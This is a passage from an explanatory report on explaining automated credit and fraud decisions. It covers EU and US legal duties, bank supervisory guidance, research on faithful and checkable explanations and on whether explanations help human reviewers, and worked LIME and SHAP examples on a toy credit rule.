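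Lenders can also avoid Article 15(1)(h) altogether by having a person make the decision. That is legitimate if an employee really considers the case, but if the employee approves whatever the system recommends, the decision is automated in substance. The time the employee spent on the file, one of the fields suggested for the decision record, may be the best evidence of whether they considered the case.

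### The Consumer Credit Directive and the AI Act

The EU's new Consumer Credit Directive, which has applied since 20 November 2026, is broader in this respect. Under Article 18(8), a consumer can demand human intervention whenever a creditworthiness assessment involves automated processing of personal data, even if an employee made the final decision. The lender must then clearly explain the assessment, including the logic and risks of the automated processing and its effect on the decision. The consumer can also give their view and ask the lender to review the assessment and the decision.

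For the credit refusal, the right to a review is more useful to the applicant than another letter. An employee who looks up the debt figure at the credit bureau may find that it is wrong. But the review has a weakness as a check on the explanation, because the lender conducts it. If the lender's software reports the wrong reasons, the reviewer will probably see the same ones.

Article 86 of the EU's AI Act covers decisions made using "high-risk" AI systems, a legal category that includes systems for scoring individuals' creditworthiness. People seriously affected by such a decision have a right to ask whoever used the system for a clear and meaningful explanation of the system's role in the procedure and of the main elements of the decision. This right, too, applies whether or not a person made the final decision. It is available only to the extent that other EU law does not already provide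 it, so in consumer credit the GDPR and the directive will often take precedence.

The high-risk category for credit scoring excludes systems that detect financial fraud, so the cardholders whose payments the fraud system wrongly flagged could not rely on Article 86. The Act also isn't meant to cover software that only executes rules written entirely by people. If the lender's managers wrote the rule about debt and account history themselves, the software applying it probably isn't an AI system, but it could be if a program learned the same rule from data. The GDPR covers both kinds of rule.

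The AI Act's logging duties could make explanations easier to check. High-risk systems must be able to record events automatically, and the companies that supply and use them must generally keep the logs for at least six months (financial firms keep them under their own record-keeping rules). But the Act does not list the fields each log entry must contain for credit systems, so a lender could keep compliant logs that nobody can use to replay a refusal. Six months is also much shorter than CK's case lasted, so a lender that deletes its logs as soon as it is allowed to could lose the evidence for both sides long before a court asks for it.

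These high-risk duties are not yet in force. The Omnibus, an EU law of July 2026 that amended the AI Act, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for systems of this kind. Article 86 depends on the same high-risk classification, so applicants may not be able to rely on it before then.

### Reasons for refusal in the United States

American law requires explanations to contain less but is more explicit that they must be accurate. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act, which prohibits discrimination in lending, requires creditors to give refused applicants a statement of reasons. Regulation B, issued by the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), requires the reasons to be specific and to include the principal ones. Under the official commentary, they must also "relate to and accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored by a creditor".

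The CFPB's *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2023-03* (2023) applied the commentary's wording to AI. Lenders often use a sample form with a checklist of common reasons. The CFPB warned them not to tick the closest item when it wasn't the real reason. For example, if an algorithm refused someone because of their profession, giving "insufficient projected income" as the reason would probably be unlawful, even if the lender believed the profession mattered because of future income. If a lender cut a customer's credit limit because of where they shopped, "purchasing history" would probably be too vague.

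In its earlier *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022), the CFPB took the position that lenders must give accurate reasons for a refusal even if their algorithms are too complex for them to identify those reasons accurately. In effect, lenders cannot lawfully use a model to refuse people if they are unable to explain its refusals.

The CFPB withdrew both circulars on 12 May 2025, along with dozens of other guidance documents. In its Federal Register notice (2025), it argued that some of its guidance had gone beyond the statutes, that it wanted guidance only where this reduced the burden on firms, and that it was reducing enforcement anyway. It called the withdrawal "not necessarily final". The law firm Morgan Lewis still listed both circulars as withdrawn in its *CFPB Guidance Tracker Rescinded & Remaining*, updated in April 2026.

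The withdrawal did not change the duty itself, because the circulars only interpreted it:

| Text | What it adds | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Equal Credit Opportunity Act | Refused applicants are entitled to reasons | In force |
| Regulation B | Reasons must be specific and include the principal ones | In force |
| Official commentary | Reasons must accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored | In force |
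| Circular 2022-03 | A complex algorithm is no excuse | Withdrawn |
| Circular 2023-03 | How the duty applies to AI and unusual data | Withdrawn |

Even the warning about ticking the closest box still applies, because the CFPB took it from the commentary on Regulation B's sample forms. Lenders no longer have an official statement of how the old words apply to new models, and they have less reason to fear federal enforcement. State attorneys general can still bring cases, and the National Consumer Law Center (NCLC, 2025) advises consumer lawyers on how to keep using the withdrawn documents in court.

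Banks also seem to take the accuracy standard as seriously as before. In *Compliance question of the month* (July 2026), in the American Bankers Association's *ABA Banking Journal*, a bank asked how to explain why it had refused a mortgage to an applicant with a strong credit score and enough income, but no permanent right to stay in the country. The bank had doubted that the income would continue, and asked whether to write "insufficient income" or "immigration status" on the notice. The journal replied that neither was the actual reason and suggested "unable to determine continuation or stability of income".

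That bank knew its own reason and only had to find the right words. With a scoring model, somebody first has to work out which factors were the principal ones, and the commentary on Regulation B allows several methods. One is to compare the applicant's points for each factor with the average for people who only just passed. Another is to compare them with the average for all applicants. The two can disagree, as this example with invented points shows:

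| | Debt | Account history | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refused applicant | 10 | 20 | 30 |
| Average of people who just passed | 25 | 30 | 55 |
| Average of all applicants | 30 | 45 | 75 |

Compared with people who just passed, the applicant is 15 points short on debt and 10 on account history, so debt is listed first. Compared with all applicants, the applicant is 20 points short on debt and 25 on account history, so account history is listed first. Both lists contain factors that the model scored, and a lender could defend either one. A regulator checking the stated reasons therefore needs to know which comparison the lender used, as well as the model.

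American law also separates explaining a credit score from explaining a decision. Under the Fair Credit Reporting Act, anyone who relies on a credit score to turn a person down must disclose the key factors that lowered the score, generally no more than four. The rule covers landlords, employers and insurers as well as lenders. But the CFPB, quoting the commentary, pointed out that listing those factors does not give a lender's reasons for refusing credit. The lender may have refused because of something the score leaves out.

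A notice can meet the accuracy standard and still leave the applicant badly informed. Cohen reports in *Lenders that turn down a credit application must say so*, an article on the rules as of November 2026, that the lender may write "length of residence" instead of "too short a period of residence". For the credit refusal, the lender could write only "debt" and "length of account history". Both reasons are accurate, but the applicant could wrongly conclude that lower debt alone would have been enough. The lender can also leave the reasons out at first and instead tell the applicant that they have 60 days to ask for them.

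### Discrimination, and a new law in Colorado

The CFPB amended Regulation B in 2026. Cooley's *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B* lists three main changes, in force since 21 July, none of which affects the statement of reasons. The regulation no longer recognises the "effects test", under which a lender could be liable for a neutral rule that disproportionately harmed a protected group, and this change does affect what a regulator will want explained.

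If most people living in the postcode from the credit refusal belonged to one ethnic group, a higher refusal rate there could have been the start of a case under the effects test. National Law Review's *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards* quotes the new commentary, under which a neutral criterion is prohibited only if someone designed or applied it as a proxy with the intention of favouring or disadvantaging a protected group.

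The decisive question under Regulation B is now why the lender chose the rule, which the record of one refusal doesn't show. Replaying the decision would prove that the rule doesn't use postcodes, but not what anyone intended by choosing it. The lender would need to keep the documents from when it adopted version 4, including those on any alternatives it rejected.

Colorado's amended AI law will give applicants rights that Regulation B does not. From 1 January 2027, banks will have to disclose their use of AI in decisions that affect customers, show people all the data the AI used to deny them a loan or an account, and let them correct mistakes, according to *What Colorado's amended AI law means for banks* (Crosman, 2026). *Colorado’s AI Rules Reach Loan Servicing and Debt Collection* (PYMNTS, 2026) reports that the state has since adopted rules that extend to those two activities. Seeing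 the data would let the applicant in the credit refusal catch a wrong debt figure, but not check what the system did with a correct one.

### What supervisors expect of banks

Boards and regulators hold none of these rights. Supervisors mostly deal with explanations through guidance on *model risk*, the risk of losses or bad decisions from relying on a flawed or misused model. Since April 2026, the main document for US banks has been *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), known as SR 26-2, which the Federal Reserve issued with two other agencies. It replaced SR 11-7, which banks had used since 2011.

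SR 26-2 doesn't entitle customers to an explanation. Its closest equivalent to checking an explanation is "effective challenge", in which objective experts analyse a model critically and get it changed where necessary. These experts need to be independent of the people who built the model and have enough standing in the bank to be listened to. When a model is hard to assess from its theory, the guidance suggests that "interpretability measures" or a comparison with other models may be more practical. It doesn't explain how to test whether such a measure describes the model accurately, so a bank could satisfy its own reviewers with an attribution that nobody has verified.

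A bank also will not face criticism solely for ignoring the guidance, although supervisors can still act on violations of law or unsafe practices. The guidance is narrower than its title suggests. It is aimed mainly at banks with more than $30 billion in assets, and it excludes simple rule-based software with no statistical, economic or financial theory behind it, which might include the lender's rule. A footnote also excludes generative AI (systems that produce text or other content) and agentic AI (systems that carry out tasks on their own), on the grounds that they are new and changing quickly. This leaves banks to decide how to govern these systems.

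SR 26-2 acknowledges that a bank might never see the code or data behind a vendor's model, but says the bank should still understand the model's design and monitor its results. The guidance's passage on roles and responsibilities gives the board of directors no specific task. The international capital standards mentioned earlier are more helpful to directors who want to know what to ask for.

The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, partly filled the gap on 4 November 2026 with a framework for its examiners. It covers generative and agentic AI, which it calls "super intelligence", the current administration's preferred term for AI. National Law Review's *OCC's New AI Supervisory Framework* reports that examiners may look at whether a bank keeps enough records to reconstruct significant AI actions, and whether it can suspend a system or reverse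 what it did. Greenberg Traurig's *OCC Issues AI Supervisory Framework For Generative And Agentic Systems* (2026) lists the ability to explain or trace outputs among the factors that may affect how risky a use is, alongside the consequences of a mistake and the system's freedom to act. The law firm cites the OCC's example that a simple rule-based agent that can initiate payments may be riskier than a sophisticated model that only drafts internal documents.

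This framework creates no new duties either, but it shows banks what an examiner may ask to see. Crowell & Moring's *OCC's AI Examiner Framework* (2026) advises banks that their records of approvals and interventions can help show whether human oversight was effective. A bank that claims an employee reviews every refusal should expect to show how often that employee disagreed with the system. It also stresses that existing law still applies when a bank uses AI. If a language model writes the reasons for a credit refusal, Regulation B still requires them to be the actual reasons, regardless of what SR 26-2 leaves out.

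Canada's guideline E-23, which takes effect in May 2027, instead counts AI and machine-learning methods as models, so federally regulated banks and insurers must apply the same controls to them as to their other models. The International Association of Insurance Supervisors says insurers should fit the depth of an explanation to its audience, as the four versions of the credit refusal do.

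## Plausible, faithful and checkable explanations

Regulation B requires a lender's reasons to be accurate, but an applicant can usually judge only whether they sound right. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) calls an explanation *plausible* to the extent that it convinces people, and *faithful* to the extent that it reflects how the model reached its output. (NLP is natural language processing, the branch of AI that deals with text.) Anyone who has to rely on someone else's explanation also needs it to be *checkable*, meaning that someone other than its author could test it and might refute it. This requires a specific statement and enough access to the system.

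### Each property without the others

The lender could give the refused applicant any of these answers:

| Answer | Plausible | Faithful | Checkable |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Rule 4b applied to your application." | No | Yes | No |
| "You applied before noon. We would have granted the same application in the afternoon." | No | No | Yes |
| "We weighed up all your circumstances and felt that this loan would put you under strain." | Yes | No | No |

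The answer about Rule 4b is true, because that is the lender's internal name for the rule about debt and account history. But it means nothing to the applicant, and nobody can test it if the lender has since deleted the rule. The applicant can show that the answer about noon is false by resubmitting the application after lunch. Most people would accept only the answer about strain. That answer is false, because the rule considers only debt and account history, not the applicant's other circumstances. The applicant can't test it either, because it doesn't predict the result of any other application.

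Jacovi and Goldberg warn that a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case. In their example, a judge sees a prediction that someone will reoffend and believes the reasons given for it. A judge who found the reasons absurd would at least be wary.

Jacovi and Goldberg also argue that human judgement should play no part in measuring faithfulness, because people who understood the model well enough to judge would not need the explanation. Asking analysts whether an explanation seems accurate only measures its plausibility. They apply the same standard to models that are supposed to be readable, and treat "inherently interpretable" as a claim that needs verifying. For the lender, that means checking that its software runs the rule printed in its manual.

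Researchers have not agreed on what a model's "reasoning process" is, so faithfulness is hard to define exactly. Jacovi and Goldberg find that researchers rely on assumptions they rarely state. One is that two models reason alike if and only if they make the same predictions. This assumption can mislead a tester who has seen only some of the predictions. In the credit refusal, everyone in the applicant's postcode has high debt, so a rule based on postcode and a rule based on debt would give identical results there. The tester would need applications from elsewhere to find out which rule the lender uses. Another common assumption is that each input contributes independently of the others. This is false in this case, because high debt changes the decision only for people with a long account history.

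Faithfulness also comes in degrees. Suppose the lender tells everyone it refuses, "Your debt is too high," and these applicants fall into three groups of equal size. The sentence gives the full reason to those with high debt and a long history. It leaves out a reason that was enough by itself for those with high debt and a short history, and it is false for those with low debt and a short history. Jacovi and Goldberg call a perfectly faithful explanation a "unicorn" and would rather measure for which models and cases an explanation is faithful enough to use. A board could use a figure like that, but it doesn't help an applicant whose explanation is wrong.

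### What makes an explanation checkable

An explanation is checkable if it meets five conditions:

1. It makes a definite claim.
2. The claim predicts what will happen in some test.
3. The tester has the access that the test requires.
4. The tester is not the author.
5. A failed test has a consequence that the author stated beforehand.

Conditions 1 and 2 make it possible for an explanation to fail a test. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026), a paper on explaining AI models, requires this because almost anything would count as an explanation if the check could not fail. Conditions 3 to 5 are about whether anyone can run the test, whether they have a reason to run a hard one, and whether the result matters.

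The explanation "We refused your application because of your financial profile" meets none of the conditions. The profile could include anything in the file, so no fact about the applicant could contradict the explanation.

To make a definite claim, the lender has to name the facts: "We refused your application because your debt was high and your account history was short. Either was enough, and we used nothing else." This explanation is better because it is specific enough to be false, but the applicant still doesn't know how to check it.

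The next version adds predictions: "If you change only the debt to low, or only the account history to long, our rule will still refuse the application. If you change both, it will grant the loan. If you change only the postcode, the decision will stay the same." These predictions rule out different false explanations. If the debt, the account history or the postcode alone had decided the case, changing that one fact would lead to a loan. The prediction about changing both facts is essential because a lender that refused everybody would pass the other tests.

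To run any of these tests, the applicant needs a way to try changed applications on the rule. This is called *black-box access*, which means being able to send inputs to a system and see its outputs, but not to inspect it. The lender could offer this on a web page that runs version 4 and doesn't count the attempts as real applications.

The lender should let an outsider, such as a consumer advice centre, run the tests and choose further ones. The lender's own staff could run the tests too, but people who wrote an explanation know which tests it will pass.

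Finally, the lender has to say what it will do if a test fails. Otherwise it can blame the web page and leave the refusal as it is. The complete explanation might be:

> We refused your application of 3 March because your debt was high and your account history was short. Either was enough, and we used nothing else. Our rule will still refuse the application if you change only one of these facts, but will grant it if you change both. Changing only your postcode will make no difference. You, or an adviser you choose, can try these and any other changes on our test page until 3 March next year, without affecting your credit record. If any result differs from what we have told you, we will withdraw this explanation, tell you the actual reason and have a member of staff decide your application again.

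Predictions about a large scoring model will sometimes fail even if the explanation is mostly right. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* accepts that the result of a check is then a matter of degree. The lender could predict that a certain reduction in debt would get at least 95 of 100 similar applicants a loan. It has to set that threshold before the test. Otherwise, it could see a result of 80 and decide that was good enough.

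A bank can't offer a public test page for its fraud system, because thieves would use it too. But someone other than the person who receives the explanation can do the testing. The bank can give test access to a regulator or an auditor, and tell the cardholder who has it.

### A true explanation of a wrong decision

If the letter passes every test, it describes the rule accurately, but the refusal may still be a mistake. Suppose the credit bureau confused the applicant with someone else of the same name. The rule did use the "high" debt figure, so the explanation is true, but the debt should not have counted against this applicant. The refusal still stands if the account really is too new, but if the account is also older than the lender's records show, the applicant should have had the loan. A lender can also give a false reason, such as the postcode, for a refusal that its rule and correct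 data fully support.

A "right" decision can mean one that follows the rule or one that turns out well. In *In Search of Verifiability*, Fok and Weld (2023) imagine an AI system that recommends granting two identical loan applications. One borrower repays and the other defaults. Judged by outcome, the lender was right to follow the advice once and wrong once, although nobody could have told the two applications apart. Fok and Weld prefer to ask whether, at the time of the decision, following the AI could be expected to give the better result.

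The difference is large in lending. In the first section's calculation, a lender charging 10% interest refused applicants with a 20% chance of default because it would lose money on them on average. The policy is right for the lender, even though 80 out of 100 such applicants would have repaid. An explanation of one of those refusals can be true without showing that the applicant would have defaulted.

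An explanation can help people make better decisions without being true of the model. Jacovi and Goldberg describe an imaginary system that highlights random meaningful words in a text when its output is correct, and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would soon learn to trust the outputs that came with highlighted words, and their decisions would improve, even though the highlights had nothing to do with how the system produced its outputs.

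Fok and Weld conclude that, for someone deciding a single case, it matters more that an explanation lets them verify the answer than that it is faithful. If someone guesses the solution to an equation and then proves it, the proof is useful even though it doesn't describe how they found the solution. This is a good argument for an analyst deciding whether to override a refusal, but it doesn't work for the applicant's notice under Regulation B, which has to give the reasons the lender actually used, even if there was another good reason.

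### When explanations help people catch errors

In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020) noticed a flaw in earlier experiments that had found people decided better when an AI system explained its recommendations. In each experiment, the AI alone would have done better still. In one study of fake hotel reviews, people were right 51% of the time on their own and 75% with the AI, while the AI was right 87% of the time by itself. People in a study like this can improve just by agreeing with the AI more often, without understanding anything it shows them.

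Bansal and colleagues therefore chose tasks on which people and the AI were about equally good. They recruited 1,626 online workers, and about 100 completed each version of the experiment. The workers judged whether reviews of beers or books were positive, or answered logic questions from a law school admission test. Those who worked with the AI saw its recommendation and confidence. Some also saw an explanation, either highlighted words in the review or a short argument for the logic question.

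On beer reviews, people were right 82% of the time alone, 89% with the AI's recommendation and confidence, and 88% when they also saw an explanation of the recommended answer. The explanations made no significant difference on the other tasks either. For beer reviews and logic questions, explaining the recommended answer made people more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong, and the two effects roughly cancelled out. For book reviews, explanations instead improved accuracy by 5% on the AI's mistakes, perhaps because most people found those mistakes easy to spot. Better highlighting of the reviews would probably not have helped, because phrases that one of the researchers picked by hand did no better than those the software picked.

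*Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2022) tested the hypothesis that people ignore explanations when checking them takes as much work as doing the task. In five studies, 731 people had to say which of four exits led out of a maze. A simulated AI gave the right answer 80% of the time. The main measure was *overreliance*, the share of the AI's wrong answers that people accepted.

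In the first study, half the participants also saw the AI's proposed path drawn on the maze. When the AI was wrong, the path went through a wall, so anyone who followed it could see the mistake. The path reduced overreliance on the AI in mazes of 50 by 50 squares, because finding the exit was hard but following a line was still easy. It did not reduce overreliance in mazes of 10 by 10 or 25 by 25 squares. Written directions for the same path ("left, up, right") were no better than no explanation. In a later study, people accepted fewer wrong answers when they earned 50 cents for each correct answer instead of one cent.

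When the line turned blue after crossing a wall, overreliance fell to zero, although only 15 people saw that version. The result depends on the design of the explanations, which contained a visible fault whenever the answer was wrong. When a scoring model wrongly refuses someone, the analyst sees no such fault.

Fok and Weld, who also worked on the beer review study, generalise from results like these to argue that explanations improve decisions only to the extent that they let people verify the answer. If an AI system answers that Einstein was born in Ulm and highlights the sentence in a trusted source, the reader can verify it at a glance. If it calls a film review positive and highlights the enthusiastic opening, the reader may not read to the end, where the reviewer calls the film terrible.

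Fok and Weld classified the results of 29 experimental tasks by whether people working with the AI did better than either would have done alone. They did in all five tasks where the explanation let people verify the answer. In 21 others, including one on lending and one on fraud, they didn't. In the remaining three, they did better both with and without explanations. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because Fok and Weld decided for themselves which explanations allowed verification, and the results were already published. Still, the pattern fits the maze studies well, and it suggests asking what an analyst could look up or follow with the help of any proposed explanation.

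### Experiments with fraud analysts

Online workers judging beer reviews are very different from a bank's analysts. In *How can I choose an explainer?*, Jesus, Bento and colleagues (2021) tested three professional fraud analysts on real payments to an online retailer. The retailer's model was uncertain about all of these payments, and the researchers chose the sample so that half were fraudulent.

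With only the data about each payment, the analysts were right 62% of the time. When they also saw the model's score, their accuracy fell to 51%, about chance, although they took 45 seconds to decide instead of 60. Adding attributions that showed the six most influential inputs raised accuracy to between 57% and 60%, depending on the method, but the gain over the score alone was not statistically significant. The analysts also did no better with explanations than with the payment data alone.

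Amarasinghe, Rodolfa and colleagues (2022), in *On the Importance of Application-Grounded Experimental Design for Evaluating Explainable ML Methods*, ran a more realistic version with the same three analysts. Fraud made up 15% of the payments, as in the real review queue, and analysts could pass doubtful cases to a senior colleague. The main measure was the share of possible revenue the retailer lost through wrong decisions. On this measure, letting a fraudulent payment through cost almost four times as much as blocking a legitimate one of the same value.

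The researchers also made up fake explanations. Some listed random inputs, and others listed irrelevant ones, such as the last two digits of the computer's internet address. The analysts reviewed 500 payments with each kind of information:

| What the analysts saw | Revenue lost | Seconds per payment | Fraud caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payment data only | 9.5% | 79 | 49% |
| Data and score | 8.9% | 51 | 49% |
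| Data, score and real attributions (three methods) | 9.7–11.6% | 58–67 | 38–41% |
| Data, score and random inputs | 9.0% | 56 | 39% |
| Data, score and irrelevant inputs | 9.7% | 62 | 30% |

The score saved the analysts almost half a minute per payment. Adding real attributions used up some of that time and did not significantly change the revenue lost. Fake attributions did about as well as real ones. The analysts also caught less fraud with real attributions than with the score alone, although this difference was not significant either.

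The analysts nevertheless liked the real attributions. They felt sure of 27–36% of their decisions when they had the attributions and 24% when they had only the score. A board that asked its analysts whether the explanations were useful would probably have kept paying for them.

Accuracy would also have misled the board. With 15% fraud, someone who approved every payment would be right 85% of the time, more often than the analysts were in any part of the experiment. Whether an explanation helps therefore depends on how much mistakes cost, which differs between a retailer and a lender.

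These experiments can't settle the matter for all analysts. The same three people took part in both, and they saw the data alone first, then the score, and then the explanations, so practice may have affected the comparison. Both teams tested only attributions, which tell an analyst what influenced the score and leave open whether the payment was fraudulent. (These methods have faults of their own, which may have made them less useful.)

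### Newer studies of credit, security and money laundering

Recent experiments on credit and similar predictions have also found little benefit. In *Exploring the Impact of Explainable AI and Cognitive Capabilities on Users' Decisions* (2025), people decided on loan applications with different kinds of AI assistance, which made no significant difference to their accuracy. They rated the explanations fairly easy to understand, at 3.67 out of 5 on average. But they rated their experience with loan applications at only 1.83 out of 5, so working credit officers might do better.

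Explanations in fluent prose don't seem to solve the problem. *From Text to Trust* (2025) reports that when people predicted incomes or reoffending, analyses written by a language model changed neither their accuracy nor their reliance on the AI. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026), which covered 6,400 decisions, explanations again left accuracy unchanged, but people followed the AI more often when it gave a neutral or mildly persuasive explanation than when it gave only a prediction. Extremely persuasive explanations had less of this effect, perhaps because people found them unconvincing. An explanation that raises acceptance without raising accuracy is bad for a lender because it weakens the human check on the system.

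The results from security are better. *ContextBuddy* (2025) tested an AI assistant that pointed out the relevant features to people investigating security alerts. They were right 86.5% of the time with one version of its guidance and 65.4% without it. Most of the gain came from false alarms, which nobody recognised without help but people identified correctly 53.8% of the time with the guidance. A version that showed all the features alongside a shorter selection did no better than no assistant, because people were unsure which to use. The study was probably very small, as all these percentages are consistent with 13 people investigating four alerts each.

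*Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent* (Bono, 2025) reports a randomised trial in which security analysts sorted suspicious emails. Analysts with a Microsoft AI agent had 77% better accuracy than a control group and did not simply approve the agent's verdicts that an email was malicious. Bono, who works for Microsoft, attributes part of the analysts' gain in speed to the agent's explanations. But the analysts saw the verdicts and explanations together, so the trial is better evidence that the agent helps than that its explanations do.

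Studies of AI explanations in money laundering detection have mostly recorded users' opinions. *Detection, Attribution, Narration* (2026) describes a system for finding money mules, people whose accounts criminals use to move stolen money. After a month of live use, three analysts reported that its written explanations made alerts easier to sort and drew their attention to warning signs they didn't usually monitor. The share of alerts worth pursuing rose from 61% to over 89%, but the comparison was with an older rule-based system, so the increase reflects the new system as a whole, not just its explanations.

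In *Knowledge-Integrated Representation Learning for Crypto Anomaly Detection under Extreme Label Scarcity* (2026), 24 specialists preferred explanations that traced the path of the money over those that listed influential features. This is encouraging because an investigator can follow transfers from account to account, much as the maze participants followed a line. But the specialists only rated the explanations, and the fraud experiments showed that ratings may be a poor indicator of performance.

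*How Analysts Use AI in High-Stakes Crime Linkage* (2026) studied analysts who work out which crimes the same offender may have committed. The analysts often checked the AI's suggestions against their traditional methods, and the paper recommends building those methods into the software.

It may be possible to predict which explanations will help before running a large trial. *Explanations are a Means to an End* (2025) proposes calculating how much useful information an explanation adds to what people already know. By this measure, explanations of reviews in Bansal and colleagues' data added almost nothing in most cases. Explanations did improve people's decisions in a different study, on detecting deceptive texts. That may be because people are poor at this task on their own, as in the study of fake hotel reviews, so even agreeing with the AI more often would help.

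The analyst can quickly verify the two facts behind the credit refusal, because the version of the explanation written for the analyst names the source of each. An attribution that assigns 60% of the responsibility to debt gives the analyst nothing to look up. No explanation can let the analyst verify that the applicant would have defaulted.

A lender can test whether this works on its own staff. It could put invented applications with known errors into the analysts' queue, show a random half with the explanation and the other half with only the decision, and count the errors the analysts catch in each half. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 50% to 65% in the share of errors caught, it would need about 170 errors in each half. It should mix in plenty of correct refusals, because an analyst who overturned every refusal would catch every error.

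### Definitions before methods

Firms that buy explanation software rarely have evidence of this kind. In *Position: Explainability Research Must Prioritize Foundations over Ad-hoc Methods*, Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues, including Rudin (2026), argue that researchers have worked in the wrong order, inventing methods before deciding what the explanations are for and how to tell whether they succeed. They used a language model to classify 617 explainability papers from three leading machine-learning conferences in 2023 and 2024. It found that 77% of the papers proposed a new method, but only 11% formally defined their goal and 11% included a study with users. These percentages are approximate, because they checked only 25 of the model's answers by hand and agreed with 22.

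The team also surveyed 34 researchers and practitioners who had used explanation methods. Of these, 44% said they didn't know how to check the quality of an explanation, and 24% had either not tested whether their explanations were faithful or assumed they were. While 53% had chosen their method because it was easy to implement or well documented, 29% had chosen it because rigorous research supported it.

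Moshkovitz and colleagues want work on methods to continue, but they ask authors to define their objective, make claims that an experiment could refute, test faithfulness, name a real use and evaluate the explanations with users in that setting. They cite counterfactual explanations as an example of a clear objective, because a method either finds the smallest change to the input that alters the output or it doesn't.

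Moshkovitz and colleagues consider the objection that deep learning, the use of large neural networks, also advanced faster than its theory and did very well. They answer that deep learning had a clear measure of progress, because predictions kept improving on shared tests, while explainability has none. Practitioners may feel that they have seen progress anyway, as about three quarters of those surveyed found explanation methods moderately or significantly helpful. But the fraud analysts also felt more confident in their decisions when they had attributions, even though the attributions didn't improve those decisions.

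The reply is more convincing against the demand for definitions than against the demand for evaluation. To find that three popular methods failed to help the analysts, Amarasinghe and colleagues needed a real task, the cost of each kind of mistake and a control group, but not an agreed definition of an explanation. Jacovi and Goldberg called for a formal definition of faithfulness in 2020, and six years later Moshkovitz and colleagues still describe several tests of it that can give conflicting results for the same method. A lender can't wait for researchers to settle this, but it can decide what each explanation is for and test it for that purpose. It can count the errors that analysts catch using their version and how often the predictions in the applicant's letter come true.

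## Explanations computed after the decision

LIME, SHAP and counterfactual explanations are among the best-known post-hoc explanation methods. They work by running the model on altered inputs, so a lender can use them even when nobody can interpret the model's inner workings. Each method answers a narrower question than "Why did you refuse me?", and the credit refusal is simple enough to show exactly which question each one answers.

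In the formulas below, f is 1 if the rule refuses an applicant and 0 if it grants the loan. The three inputs are 1 for high debt, a short account history and an address in this applicant's postcode, so this applicant is (1, 1, 1).

### LIME

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) introduced LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations) in *Why Should I Trust You?* as a way to explain "the predictions of any classifier in an interpretable and faithful manner". It has four steps:

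1. Invent a large number of similar applicants by changing some of the real applicant's inputs at random.
2. Run the model on each of them.
3. Fit a linear formula, g = w₀ + w₁·debt + w₂·history + w₃·postcode, choosing the weights that make the average of (g − f)² as small as possible. LIME gives closer neighbours more influence and drops inputs that contribute little.
4. Report the weights as the importance of each input.

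Suppose the software keeps each of the applicant's three traits with probability 1/2, so all eight combinations are equally likely. The rule refuses every neighbour who keeps the high debt and half of those who lose it, so the weight for debt is 1 − 1/2 = 1/2. History also gets 1/2, and the postcode gets 0. The formula is g = 1/4 + 1/2·debt + 1/2·history.

This formula gives 1.25 for the applicant and 0.75 for someone with only one of the two traits. The correct value is 1 for both people, because the rule refuses them both. The average squared error is 1/16. Anyone who trusted the formula would think that paying off the debt makes a refusal less likely, which is false for this applicant.

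The weights also depend on how similar the neighbours are to the applicant. If the software keeps each trait with a probability of 90%, the weights for debt and history fall from 0.5 to 0.1. They approach zero as the neighbours become more similar, because the rule still refuses anyone who differs from the applicant in only one trait.

A LIME explanation is therefore a claim that a particular linear formula comes closest to the model's outputs for artificial applicants generated in a particular way, with a given average error. A lender that reports only the formula's weights leaves out the generation method and the average error, which an outsider would need to check the weights.

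### SHAP

SHAP divides the output among the inputs using *Shapley values*, a method from game theory for sharing a joint payoff among players. Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025) set out the formula in *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions*. It starts from a quantity v(S), which is the average output when the inputs in the set S have the applicant's values and the other inputs take values from some comparison group. With d inputs, the share of input j is:

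φ(j) = Σ [ |S|! · (d − |S| − 1)! / d! ] · [ v(S with j) − v(S) ]

The sum covers every set S of inputs that does not contain j, and |S| is the number of inputs in S. The formula is equivalent to switching the inputs to the applicant's values one at a time, in some order, and recording how much the average output changes at each step. Each input's share is the change it produces, averaged over all possible orders. The shares always add up to the applicant's output minus the comparison group's average output.

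The result depends on the comparison. There are at least three reasonable ones for the credit refusal:

| Inputs fixed at the applicant's values | Compared with one applicant who has none of the three traits | Compared with the population, other inputs varied independently | Compared with people who share the fixed traits |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 3/4 | 3/4 |
| Debt | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| History | 1 | 1 | 1 |
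| Postcode | 0 | 3/4 | 1 |
| Any two, or all three | 1 | 1 | 1 |

In the first comparison, the output rises from 0 to 1 as soon as either debt or history has the applicant's value. Debt comes before history in three of the six possible orders, so debt and history each get 1/2 and the postcode gets 0.

The second comparison starts at 3/4, because the rule refuses 75% of the population. Fixing the postcode changes nothing, because the software leaves people's debt and history as they were and the rule doesn't use postcode. The remaining 1/4 again goes to whichever of debt and history comes first, so each gets 1/8. The formula gives the same result for debt: 1/3·1/4 + 1/6·0 + 1/6·1/4 + 1/3·0 = 1/8.

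The third comparison uses conditional averages, taken only over people who really have the fixed traits. Everyone in the applicant's postcode has high debt, so the rule refuses all of them, and fixing the postcode raises the average from 3/4 to 1. Whichever of the three inputs is fixed first now accounts for the whole increase. Each comes first in two of the six orders, so each gets 1/3 of 1/4, or 1/12.

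| Question | Debt | History | Postcode |
|---|---|---|---|
| What separates this applicant from one with none of these traits? | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 |
| Which inputs, if we set them to the applicant's values, move the rule's output away from the population average? | 1/8 | 1/8 | 0 |
| Which facts about the applicant help an observer predict the refusal? | 1/12 | 1/12 | 1/12 |

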